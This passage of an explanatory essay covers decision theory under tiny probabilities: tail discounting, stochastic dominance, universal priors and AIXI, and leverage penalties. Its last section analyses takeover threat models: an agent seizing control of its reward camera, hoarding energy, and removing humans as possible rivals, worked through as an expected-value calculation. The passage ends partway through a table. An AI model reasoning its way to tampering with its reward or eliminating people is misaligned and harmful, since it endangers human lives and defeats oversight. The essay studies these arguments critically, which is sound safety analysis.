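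The dispute over how to group risks matters mainly for those near the threshold, such as the daily hazard, which an agent is also more likely to meet. A mugger's threat with a 1 in 10^20 chance of being real could recur every day for about 270 billion years before the combined probability reached one in a million, so the agent can ignore it under any sensible grouping.

### Repairing the threshold

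Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that neglecting small probabilities conflicts with dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some. If two insurance policies have the same price but one also covers a loss with a 1 in 10 million chance, an agent that sets this chance to zero sees no difference between them. A rule of ignoring every outcome below a probability threshold also fails in a lottery with ten million different prizes, where every outcome is below the threshold and the agent would have to ignore them all.

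Beckstead and Thomas consider a refined version of the view, often called tail discounting. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, for example the worst and best 0.01%. In the lottery, it would ignore the top 1,000 prizes and the bottom 1,000 and count the rest. It can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so it chooses the better insurance policy.

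Cibinel (2023) rejects this repair, arguing that any precise procedure for discounting leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. As an example of the first problem, suppose a catastrophe has an even chance of happening and a precaution would lower that chance by one in a billion. The catastrophe is much too likely to fall within the ignored 0.01%, so the agent counts the one-in-a-billion change in full. If the catastrophe is bad enough, the agent will accept any sacrifice to take the precaution. Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help, because one of the two problems comes back.

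Tail discounting still gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value, as Nicolaus Bernoulli wanted, and lets an agent refuse Pascal's mugger. It offers much less protection against appeals to tiny changes in a risk that is already substantial.

### Options that are worse at every level

Tarsney's proposal in *Exceeding Expectations* starts from the principle of stochastic dominance, which hardly anyone disputes. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to produce a result at least that good, and for some level it is more likely to. Suppose two tickets depend on the same fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket because both have an even chance of paying at least $1, but only the Tails ticket can pay $2. This is true even though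 the Tails ticket is worse if the coin lands heads.

Tarsney suggests that a choice is rational as long as no available option stochastically dominates it. By itself, this standard is extremely lenient. It allows someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least one person.

The rule becomes much stricter when the agent cares about the total value of the world, including parts it can't affect and doesn't know. Tarsney calls the agent's uncertainty about those parts background uncertainty. For example, an agent might choose between doing nothing and a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. For any given level of total value, the gamble can raise the total to that level if the background is up to two lives short of it, and can lower the total below that level if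 the background is less than one life above it. When the agent is very unsure about the background, all these nearby values are about equally likely. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble is more likely to raise the total to the level than to lower it below. If this is true for every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

For this to work, the probability of extreme background values must not fall off too quickly. An exponential decline is slow enough, while the tails of an ordinary bell curve are too thin. Tarsney works through an example in which the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. Each gamble in the table has an even chance of causing one death, and the columns show how likely the good result has to be:

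| Good result | Needed for a higher expected value | Needed for stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | above 25% | above about 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives saved | above 0.025% | above about 0.30% |

The two rules require almost the same chance of success for the modest gamble, but for the long shot, dominance requires a chance twelve times as high as expected value does. Raising the prize from 2,000 lives to a trillion would hardly lower the 0.30% chance that dominance requires, though it would lower the chance that expected value requires to 1 in 2 trillion.

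The same calculation applies to precautions. If an agent with this much background uncertainty can sacrifice the equivalent of one life to remove the chance of an enormous loss, it must do so when that chance is above about 0.6%. Below that it may refuse, however large the loss. The threshold is roughly the size of the sacrifice divided by a measure of how spread out the background is. The agent therefore treats a plan that requires 3,652 times the sacrifice and removes 3,652 times the risk in about the same way, as long as the total sacrifice stays small compared with the spread. This avoids most of the problems that recurring hazards cause for discounting.

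For an agent that cares about all the value in the universe, the spread is far wider than 500 lives, because nobody knows how many galaxies there are beyond the observable ones, or how many of them contain beings whose lives go well or badly. Tarsney takes a billion lives as a cautious minimum for the spread. With a spread of that size, when the alternative is saving one life for certain, dominance can require a long shot at an astronomical prize only if its chance of success is above roughly one in a billion. If the chance is 1 in 10^30, the agent may save the one life instead, even if the prize is the 10^52 future lives that Bostrom has suggested civilisation could support.

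It is odd for an agent's choices here to depend on its ignorance about distant galaxies. Critics of fanaticism faced the same complaint about ancient Egypt. Tarsney can answer that an agent which wants the world to go as well as possible should judge its options by the total, and that the principle against dominated options is much harder to doubt than intuitions about long shots. This answer is less helpful for an agent with a narrow goal. If the agent cares only about the value of a portfolio, its background consists of the assets it isn't currently deciding about, and it may know their value quite well. Tarsney argues that if an agent gives some credence to a model with slowly falling tails, its overall uncertainty will have such tails too. But that determines the shape of its uncertainty and barely constrains the spread. If the spread is small, the rule lets the agent ignore, or obsess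 over, a wide range of dangers.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Capping value and discounting tiny probabilities both stop an agent from trading a certain good for a tiny chance of something astronomically better, but the agent can still give great weight to a tiny change in a moderate probability. A thorough opponent of fanaticism would want a stronger rule, under which some sure improvement is always better than a small enough change in probability, whatever the stakes and the starting probability.

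The government that approved a million harmful measures one by one was following a rule of this kind. Such a rule can also lead an agent in a circle. To keep the numbers small, pretend that 25% counts as a tiny probability and that saving one more life in every case counts as a large enough improvement. There are four equally likely futures. Each step saves one more life in all of them and then takes away four lives in a single future:

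| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it because it puts the sure life ahead of anything that happens in one future out of four. But the last row is identical to the first, so an agent that would pay a small fee for each step could repeat the cycle indefinitely, paying each time. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between the rows, since each saves four lives on average.

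With a threshold of one in a million, the same construction needs a million futures and a million steps. This helps defenders of the rule somewhat, because nobody is likely to arrange a million trades to exploit the agent. But the preferences are still incoherent, however long the circle is. An agent whose utility can reach its ceiling escapes the circle, but only by being indifferent to every improvement after reaching it. Most people would find it easier to give up the stronger rule.

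### A permissive view

Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are both claims about what rationality requires, so it is possible to reject both. Tarsney's short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) does so. It defends permissivism, the view that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most uncompromising versions of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism, which lead to the St. Petersburg losses and the circle, respectively.

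That leaves many options in between. An agent's utility function may be bounded at any level, provided that better outcomes always get more utility. The agent may therefore be almost risk-neutral up to some unimaginably large number of lives, or become very cautious after a few hundred. It may also have incomplete preferences, with no settled ranking of some safe bets and long shots.

Tarsney argues that an agent with incomplete preferences must plan ahead to avoid exploitation. Suppose an agent has no preference between a long shot and a sure $100, or between the long shot and a sure $101. Without a plan, it might swap the $101 for the long shot and then swap the long shot for the $100, losing a dollar. If it gives up the $101 for the long shot, it must therefore intend to refuse the $100 later. Its earlier choices then rule out some later options that its preferences alone would allow.

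Defenders of fanaticism such as Wilkinson are unlikely to accept a permissive view, since it still requires rejecting one of the premises behind the devil's chain of swaps. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments for fanaticism only damage the less plausible moderate views, and that the others raise problems that fanatics also face. The St. Petersburg game supports the second point, since it raises a problem for the fanatic's own rule. A moderate view can still have drawbacks, though, and an obvious one for permissivism is that it gives an agent little guidance about how cautious to be.

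Background uncertainty provides some of the missing guidance. Tarsney holds that any view that respects stochastic dominance must very often rank options by expected value in practice, and so must sometimes give great weight to small probabilities. This could include spending on measures that slightly reduce the risk of human extinction. But agents may still decline when the probability is small enough relative to the sacrifice required. For example, there is always a tiny chance that a healthy-looking person carries an unknown pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If the future is valuable enough, expected value would require that person to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Permissivism allows them to wear either ordinary clothes or the equipment, so long as their choices are consistent with each other.

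## How the choice of prior can dictate what an agent does

A ceiling on utility, a threshold for small probabilities and a rule against dominated options all take the agent's probabilities as given. None of them would help an agent that is 99% sure a harmless action leads to disaster, because to that agent the danger isn't small. How an agent could come to believe this depends on its prior, and several results about idealised agents show how much a prior can determine by itself. The effect is easiest to see in people, who also rely heavily on what they believe before seeing any evidence.

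### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple computer game to measure how much players depend on prior knowledge. The player moves a figure along platforms and up ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Touching a pink monster, jumping on spikes or falling off the bottom sends the player back to the start. The researchers told people to finish quickly but not what the goal was. They then changed how the game looked while keeping the same layout and the same shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version:

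| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangerous things drawn as coins and ice cream, key and door as spikes and monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, so that real objects don't stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

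In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than uninformative ones, so a wrong prior was worse than having little information.

Knowing about danger is especially valuable because a player who recognises spikes doesn't have to die on them to learn to avoid them. People aren't born with all of this knowledge. According to developmental studies that Dubey and colleagues cite, infants expect objects to hold together from about two months but can't tell a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months. Parents usually stop infants from learning about cliffs by trial and error.

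Prior knowledge can also lower a player's score. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The researchers also tested a program that learned by trial and error, on a smaller game. It needed about 4 million inputs whether or not the pictures made sense, while people needed about 3,000 with sensible pictures and 6,500 without. Yet even this program had a prior of sorts. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its type of neural network treats similar-looking patches alike. (Language models are a different case, since they pick up many human expectations from human text.)

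An agent without human priors has to either learn what people already know or make assumptions instead. It can learn from its mistakes when they only restart the game. If one mistake would be fatal, it has to act on its assumptions, including assumptions about what other agents will do. People also have rich expectations about how others will act, though the experiment did not test those expectations.

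### The universal prior and AIXI

The most ambitious attempt at a neutral set of assumptions is the universal prior, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and favours the simple ones. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the environment gets a weight of

2^−K

An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with a weight of about one in a million. Evidence can quickly overcome a weight this low. For example, someone who records 20 coin tosses ends up believing in a particular sequence that had a one-in-a-million chance beforehand. No computable environment gets a weight of zero, so the agent never rules one out in advance.

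The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this prior with expected utility in 2000 to define an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It then updates its weights on all computable environments and picks the next action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of what a perfect learner would do.

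The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice among them hardly matters. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice can matter a great deal for AIXI. This is because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a predictor sees what happened whether or not it guessed correctly.

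In one example, a universal prior gives an agent with a finite lifetime no reason to prefer any action to any other. Suppose the agent has two possible actions at each step. In the language chosen to define the prior, every program starts with a string of bits, one for each step of the agent's life, and a 1 means that the two actions swap their effects at that step. All strings are equally likely, so both actions always offer the same mixture of results.

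### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other example, the dogmatic prior, discourages the agent from departing from a fixed policy, which can be any policy a program can compute, such as "always do nothing". They build this prior by adding one environment to an ordinary universal prior. As long as the agent follows the policy, the added environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there for ever, which they call going to hell.

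Next, the new environment is mixed with the ordinary prior and gets nearly all the weight. For a small number ε (epsilon), its share is 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior's share is ε/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.01, these shares are about 99% and 1%. The mixture is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

Now let V be the average reward, on the scale from 0 to 1, that the ordinary prior predicts for following the policy. The agent compares two values:

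value of conforming = V

value of deviating ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Conforming has an expected value of V under both parts of the mixture. Deviating earns nothing in the 99% case and at most 1, the maximum reward, in the other, so its expected value is at most 0.01. The agent therefore conforms whenever V is above 0.01, and deviates only if it expects almost no reward from conforming. If conforming means doing nothing and earns 0.02, the agent keeps doing nothing even when some untried action would earn 1 for ever.

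Experience cannot change this while the agent conforms. Each observation is as likely under the threatening environment as under the ordinary prior, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares at 99% and 1%. The same thing happened to the agent that removed a supposed danger and then saw only quiet days. Hutter had proved that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's future reward converges to the truth, so the dogmatic agent can still become an excellent forecaster of everything it sees and be wrong only about the actions it never takes.

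A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI must predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the policy its prior enforces gets only every third bit right. AIXI would stick to that policy and earn an average of 1/3 per guess, while random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that considers only the next reward would avoid this problem in this task, because threats about later rewards don't affect its choices.

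The remedies for fanaticism don't solve this problem, because the rewards are already bounded and the agent thinks hell is 99% likely. As with the two Beta priors, the fearful agent and an agent with an ordinary prior differ in their beliefs, but here quiet days never bring the fearful agent closer to changing its mind.

These results prove only that such priors exist. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose. But there is no good definition of a natural prior. A designer might require that programs in some standard language be easy to translate into the chosen language. The dogmatic language would pass this test, because with ε at 0.01 it needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary language. Requiring easy translation in both directions is stricter, but the designer still has to justify the choice of standard language.

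The problem can affect Bayesian agents that learn from rewards in general, not just AIXI, if their designers are free to reweight the prior. An exception is an agent that knows it can always get from any situation to any other and that looks further and further ahead. The dogmatic prior works by making an agent expect irreversible consequences, but this agent knows that nothing in its world is irreversible.

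### Making the agent explore

One way to overcome a bad prior is to make the agent try things it would otherwise avoid. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds periods of exploration to an otherwise Bayesian agent. Thompson sampling instead picks an environment at random, weighted by posterior probability, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again.

A dogmatic agent that used Thompson sampling would pick an environment without the threat about once in a hundred tries. If the best plan there included a forbidden action, the agent would take that action. The threatening environment gives zero probability to any reward after a forbidden action, so a single positive reward would refute it.

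Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy. BayesExp has a similar guarantee for its average performance over time. These guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap, where no other action would earn it more, counts as optimal. To prove that the agent's total losses also stay small relative to the time it has run, Leike has to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

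Exploration is therefore a good answer only when the feared outcome is reversible, because an exploring agent learns that hell is real by entering it. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A more cautious designer might want the agent to ask someone who knows, an idea that belongs with the designs for pessimistic agents.

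### When the expected utilities have no sum

AIXI's rewards can't go above 1. Removing that limit while keeping the universal prior causes a different failure. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician then at Temple University, proved two theorems about this failure.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) describes an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. After trying some inputs, the agent considers a new one. It assigns a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and these probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable rate. The agent's utility depends on the output. If its utility function is computable, the expected utilities converge if and only if that utility function is bounded.

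The proof depends on how large a number a short program can produce. Imagine all programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs. B(n) grows so wildly that, for any function a program can compute, B(n) is infinitely often the larger of the two. Suppose that the prior halves with each step down the list, so that the nth environment has a probability of 2^−n. A payoff of 2^n would be enough to cancel the penalty:

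2^n × 2^−n = 1

Because B(n) exceeds 2^n for infinitely many n, infinitely many environments contribute at least 1 to the sum, so it can't converge to a finite value. The same is true for any steeper penalty that a program can compute. The St. Petersburg game also adds up infinitely many terms of 1, but someone designed its prizes that way, whereas here the prizes come from the agent's own hypotheses.

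If utility has no upper or lower limit, some of these enormous contributions are positive and others negative, and they have no sum. This is worse than fanaticism, because a fanatic at least clearly prefers the long shot, while this agent has no basis for preferring any untried option to any other. A real machine would have to stop adding at some point, and its choice could depend on where it stopped.

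The second theorem, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to agents like AIXI that interact repeatedly with their environment. Utility depends on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions. If utility has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee as much of it as one likes, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If losses are also unbounded in this way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

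Experience doesn't solve this problem either. For any history so far, some environments reproduce it exactly and then deliver something astronomically good or bad. Since they fit everything the agent has seen, updating can't lower their probability.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result. One is for the agent's utility to depend on something other than its perceptions. He admits that his assumption that it depends only on perceptions is questionable, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. The theorem doesn't apply without this assumption, but a similar result may hold for other kinds of utility. Another way is for the utility function to be uncomputable. He gives an example that is unbounded but has finite expected values. It scores a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that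 produces it, but few people, if any, would want that as a goal.

His other two suggestions are more practical. The agent could consider fewer environments, though someone would then have to decide in advance which computable worlds to rule out. Or it could have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest approach. That guarantees that the sums converge but not that the agent behaves sensibly, since the dogmatic agent's rewards are bounded and it can still spend its life doing nothing.

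### Penalising claims of vast influence

Another way to make the sums converge is to change the prior itself. Hanson suggested that an agent should doubt claims that it can affect huge numbers of people, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls a leverage penalty. The ordinary penalty for complexity is too weak. It gives a hypothesis of 332 bits a weight of about 1 in 10^100, which is enough to offset a promise to save 10^100 lives. But a mugger can also promise to save a googolplex of lives, and that number, 10^(10^100), takes far fewer than 10^100 bits to describe.

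Hanson reasons that if one person decides the fate of N people, at most one person in N can be in that position. Someone who doesn't yet know who they are should therefore put the chance that they are the decider at no more than 1/N. Yudkowsky's version allows for several deciders and several decisive occasions, which raises the limit to 100/N.

People can still believe they are important under a penalty of this kind. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived will determine whether the reachable universe fills with 10^80 centuries of life. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 1 in 10^68, or about 226 bits of improbability. Human eyes send the brain around a million bits a second, so if only humans on Earth have the experiences that humans on Earth have, a glance around the room provides enough evidence to overcome the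 penalty.

When the mugger's offer involves a googolplex lives, the penalty becomes too large to overcome. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger responds to a refusal by opening a fiery portal in the sky, which everyone on the street can see. The agent accepts that the mugger has strange powers but still can't believe the offer, since overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take around 10^100 bits of evidence. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They imply that future people could use dark energy to support a googolplex lives. People alive today could prevent those lives by wiping themselves out, so the agent has to reject the equations too. This seems a poor model of rationality, since the agent rejects good physics because of what it would imply about the agent's own influence.

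Yudkowsky's reply is that the agent may still act sensibly, at least towards the mugger. Suppose the portal is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The agent multiplies its prior by the strength of the evidence, and then by the number of lives:

1/N × 1,000,000,000 × N = 1,000,000,000

The agent expects to save a billion lives for $5, so it pays. N has cancelled out, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to provide better evidence instead. This is an improvement on the original mugging, but it is strange that the agent hands over the money while almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky says that this makes him nervous.

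The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Before the portal opens, a probability of 1/N of saving N lives is already worth one life on average, which is a bargain at $5. And if the agent considers one such offer for every possible N, each contributes 1 and the sum is infinite again. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. A hypothesis of K bits about N lives then contributes

2^−K × 1/N × N = 2^−K

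and these contributions add up to a finite total, because the universal prior's weights sum to no more than 1. The extra penalty has much the same effect on this sum as a ceiling on utility. The difference is in what the agent believes. An agent with a ceiling can accept the dark energy equations and simply not care much about the additional lives.

Yudkowsky also suggests that an agent which meets strong evidence for something it thought absurdly improbable should ask whether its prior was wrong. If it gave a claim a probability of 1 in 10^100 and then sees evidence of ten billion to one in its favour, it should check whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether it had any good reason for such an extreme number, rather than just moving to 1 in 10^90. A sensible person would react this way, but he concedes that he hasn't specified it formally, and he calls the whole problem wide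 open.

Hanson's argument is about people, any of whom might have been the decider. Its implications are less clear for a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe, or a number on a screen, because neither a paperclip nor a number could have been in the machine's position. Yudkowsky thinks the argument can be restated without mentioning people, in terms of points in a network of causes and effects, but it is much harder to judge whether such points deserve the same treatment.

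### Death or ignorance

Universal priors can also give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1, which matters for an agent trying to survive. This happens because some programs predict the first thousand observations and then run forever without producing anything more. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the prior has to include them. The agent might give 60% to one observation and 30% to the only other, with 10% missing.

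The usual interpretation is that the missing 10% is the chance that the agent dies. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed earlier that this is equivalent to a 10% chance of entering a state with zero reward forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating the missing 10% as ignorance is just as natural. Some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, but the world may continue. The missing 10% could then belong to any continuation, so many probability distributions are compatible with the agent's beliefs. The agent judges each policy by how well it does under the worst of these distributions.

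If rewards can't be negative and zero is one of the possible rewards, both interpretations lead to the same choices. The worst continuation is then zero reward for ever, which is also what death brings. In other cases the choices can differ. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the only rewards are 1 and 2, and each step counts half as much as the one before. A safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2 but leaves half of the probability missing each time. If missing probability means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth

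2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst that can happen after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every later step. This adds another 2/3 to the risky policy, which is now worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

With negative rewards the effect can go the other way. Suppose that the safe action costs 1 and the risky action costs 2, with everything else the same:

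| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe, reward 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky, reward 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Always safe, reward −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always risky, reward −2 | −2/3 | −2 |

Under the death interpretation, an agent with negative rewards prefers the risky action because death ends its losses. Martin and his colleagues had already found that such agents can be suicidal. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent expects the losses to continue and chooses the safe action. Whether it seeks or avoids the end of its predictions therefore depends on an interpretation that its observations so far can't settle, and on where its designer set zero on the reward scale.

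Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually matches a real chance of death. They also don't think ignorance requires an agent to assume the worst. The agent could instead disregard the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and scale up the others until their predictions add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed. In the example with positive rewards, the risky policy would then be worth 2, because the agent would give no weight to the possibility that its rewards stop.

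## The case that a capable agent would remove rivals over a remote threat

An agent with a dogmatic prior may do nothing forever because it believes that any action leads to disaster. Several writers on AI safety fear that a capable agent with more ordinary beliefs would instead remove other agents, including people, as possible obstacles, even if it thought they had almost no chance of stopping it.

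Bostrom makes the general argument in *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he claims that the first superintelligent machine could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and need not be benevolent. Whatever its final goal, it would also have instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. More resources help with nearly any goal, and so does the absence of anyone who might interfere. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would often have reason to eliminate potential threats. These might include humans, who also consist of and depend on matter that the agent could use.

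The point about threats, unlike the point about resources, depends on how the agent treats small probabilities. A superintelligence might put the chance of humans stopping it at one in a million. Whether it would act on so small a chance depends on how much effort that would take and what else it could do with that effort.

### Counting the paperclips again

Bostrom argues that giving the agent a modest goal, such as making a million paperclips, would not make it stop once it had reached that goal. A "sensible Bayesian agent" would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it has only its own perceptions to go on. It would keep making paperclips in case it had miscounted, or build an enormous computer to search for some obscure way in which it could have failed. This is over-verification, spending ever more resources to reduce a tiny remaining doubt. *Superintelligence 12*,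 an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, makes the same point about an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Suppose the first count leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, and each further count reduces that chance tenfold:

| Recounts so far | Remaining doubt | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
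| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.0000000009 |
| 20 | 1 in 10^23 | 9 × 10^-24 |

The gain from recounting never reaches zero, so an agent with no other use for its resources will always count again. Capping its utility doesn't prevent this, since its utility here never exceeds 1. But if each recount reduces the agent's utility by even a billionth of the goal's value, it stops after six recounts. The argument therefore holds only for an agent with a single goal and no other use for its resources.

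The recounts also have to be independent. Counting a thousand times with the same faulty camera can't reveal the fault, so the agent would need new kinds of checks, which take more equipment and energy. Anyone who wanted the same energy, or who could switch the agent off, could stop it from finishing those checks.

A designer could tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure it has met its goal. According to the IEET summary, Bostrom replies that the agent may not reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. This seems weaker than his original argument, because an agent with a 95% threshold gains nothing from endless checking. It might still check endlessly, since it rates every plan that clears the threshold as equally good, but it no longer has a reason to. A deadline would also remove much of the incentive.

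### Guarding the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An article in The Conversation about the paper describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

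The agent's past rewards may match the number on the box, or they may match whatever number the camera records. While the camera points at the box, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so updating can't favour either. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If its reward matches the paper, the agent rules out the box hypothesis and from then on tries to make the camera record a 1 for ever.

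Such an experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the experiment costs one step's reward. The agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance, but if it is true, a paper with a 1 on it will raise the reward by 0.4 at every later step. With T steps remaining, the experiment pays when

0.01 × 0.4 × T > 0.6

or when T is above 150. If the agent gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, it needs 1.5 million steps, which a program taking 20 steps a second would complete in a day.

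Cohen and his co-authors have to assume that the agent is good at thinking of hypotheses about its reward and rational about testing them, that it has no strong innate conviction in favour of the box, and that the test puts little reward at risk. To conclude that the result would be catastrophic, they also assume that an agent could gain enough power to secure its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

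Given all this, the agent will keep reducing the risk that something damages the camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human. More energy can always reduce that risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth, and if it won, people would have none left to live on.

This problem is harder to avoid than over-verification, because the agent with the paperclips doubts something that has already happened. The agent with the camera has a future to protect, and new dangers keep appearing. The weak point seems to me to be the assumption about the agent's innate convictions, or its prior. A strong enough prior in favour of the box would make the experiment not worth running, although nobody can simply write such a prior into a system that learns most of what it believes. An agent that looked fewer than 150 steps ahead would also leave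 the camera alone in this example, and Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as one remedy.

### People who could build another superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, partly accepts the objection that humans would be too weak to threaten a superintelligence. But he replies that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a real problem for the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than building everything to withstand their next creation, or monitoring clever people who are trying to evade surveillance.

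In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky add that the first AI could be under time pressure. A competitor could force it to share the universe's resources, or even destroy it. Since the first AI doesn't control when other developers will finish, it might have to act before it is ready. They don't claim that it must kill everyone, since it could instead become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. But this may be impossible if some attacks always take resources to defend against. They also think a coalition of superintelligences would want to keep newcomers out for the same reason.

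The rival-builder argument starts from the premise that people who had built one superintelligence would try to build more, which is fairly likely. But the chance that a newcomer could catch up with an established AI that was watching for it is remote.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would then matter more than the threat. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He was more worried about weak AIs, which might be unable to make sure that people were harmless without killing them, and about AIs that are fighting each other and need resources quickly. Soares answered that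 he was only discussing an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, and that he expected any such fight to be short.

### What removal is worth

Let reaching the goal be worth 1. The agent's threat estimate, the probability it assigns to a rival stopping it, is 1 in a million. Removing the rival costs 1 in 100 million, measured as a fraction of the goal's value, and always works. The agent compares

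expected loss if it leaves the rival alone = 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 10^-6

cost of removing the rival = 10^-8

By removing its rivals, the agent saves a hundred times more expected utility than it gives up. It can reach this answer without being a fanatic or giving small probabilities extra weight. Its utility can't go above 1, and it is applying the same rule that justified covering the raisins.

Now suppose that the true risk is 1 in a billion. Removal then costs ten times what it saves, and the agent's whole reason for it is that its threat estimate is a thousand times too high. Smaller errors would not have mattered:

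| True risk | Threat estimate is too high by a factor of | Loss averted for each unit spent on removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The mistake does the agent very little harm. The agent gives up 10^-8 of the value of its goal to avert an expected loss of 10^-9, so it ends up worse off by nine billionths of that value. The rival may lose everything, but the agent doesn't count that loss unless its goal includes it.

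For the same reason, the agent has little incentive to investigate first. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or about 2 in a million, which averages 1 in a million. Finding out which is right would spare it a pointless removal half the time. That information is worth at most 4.5 billionths, less than half of what the agent would give up to remove the rival. It would therefore skip any investigation that required giving up more than 4.5 billionths.

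The calculation looks quite different if the agent has a third option. Taking Christiano's figures as upper limits, and treating a share of resources as the same share of the goal's value, the agent can compare all three:

| Option | Cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
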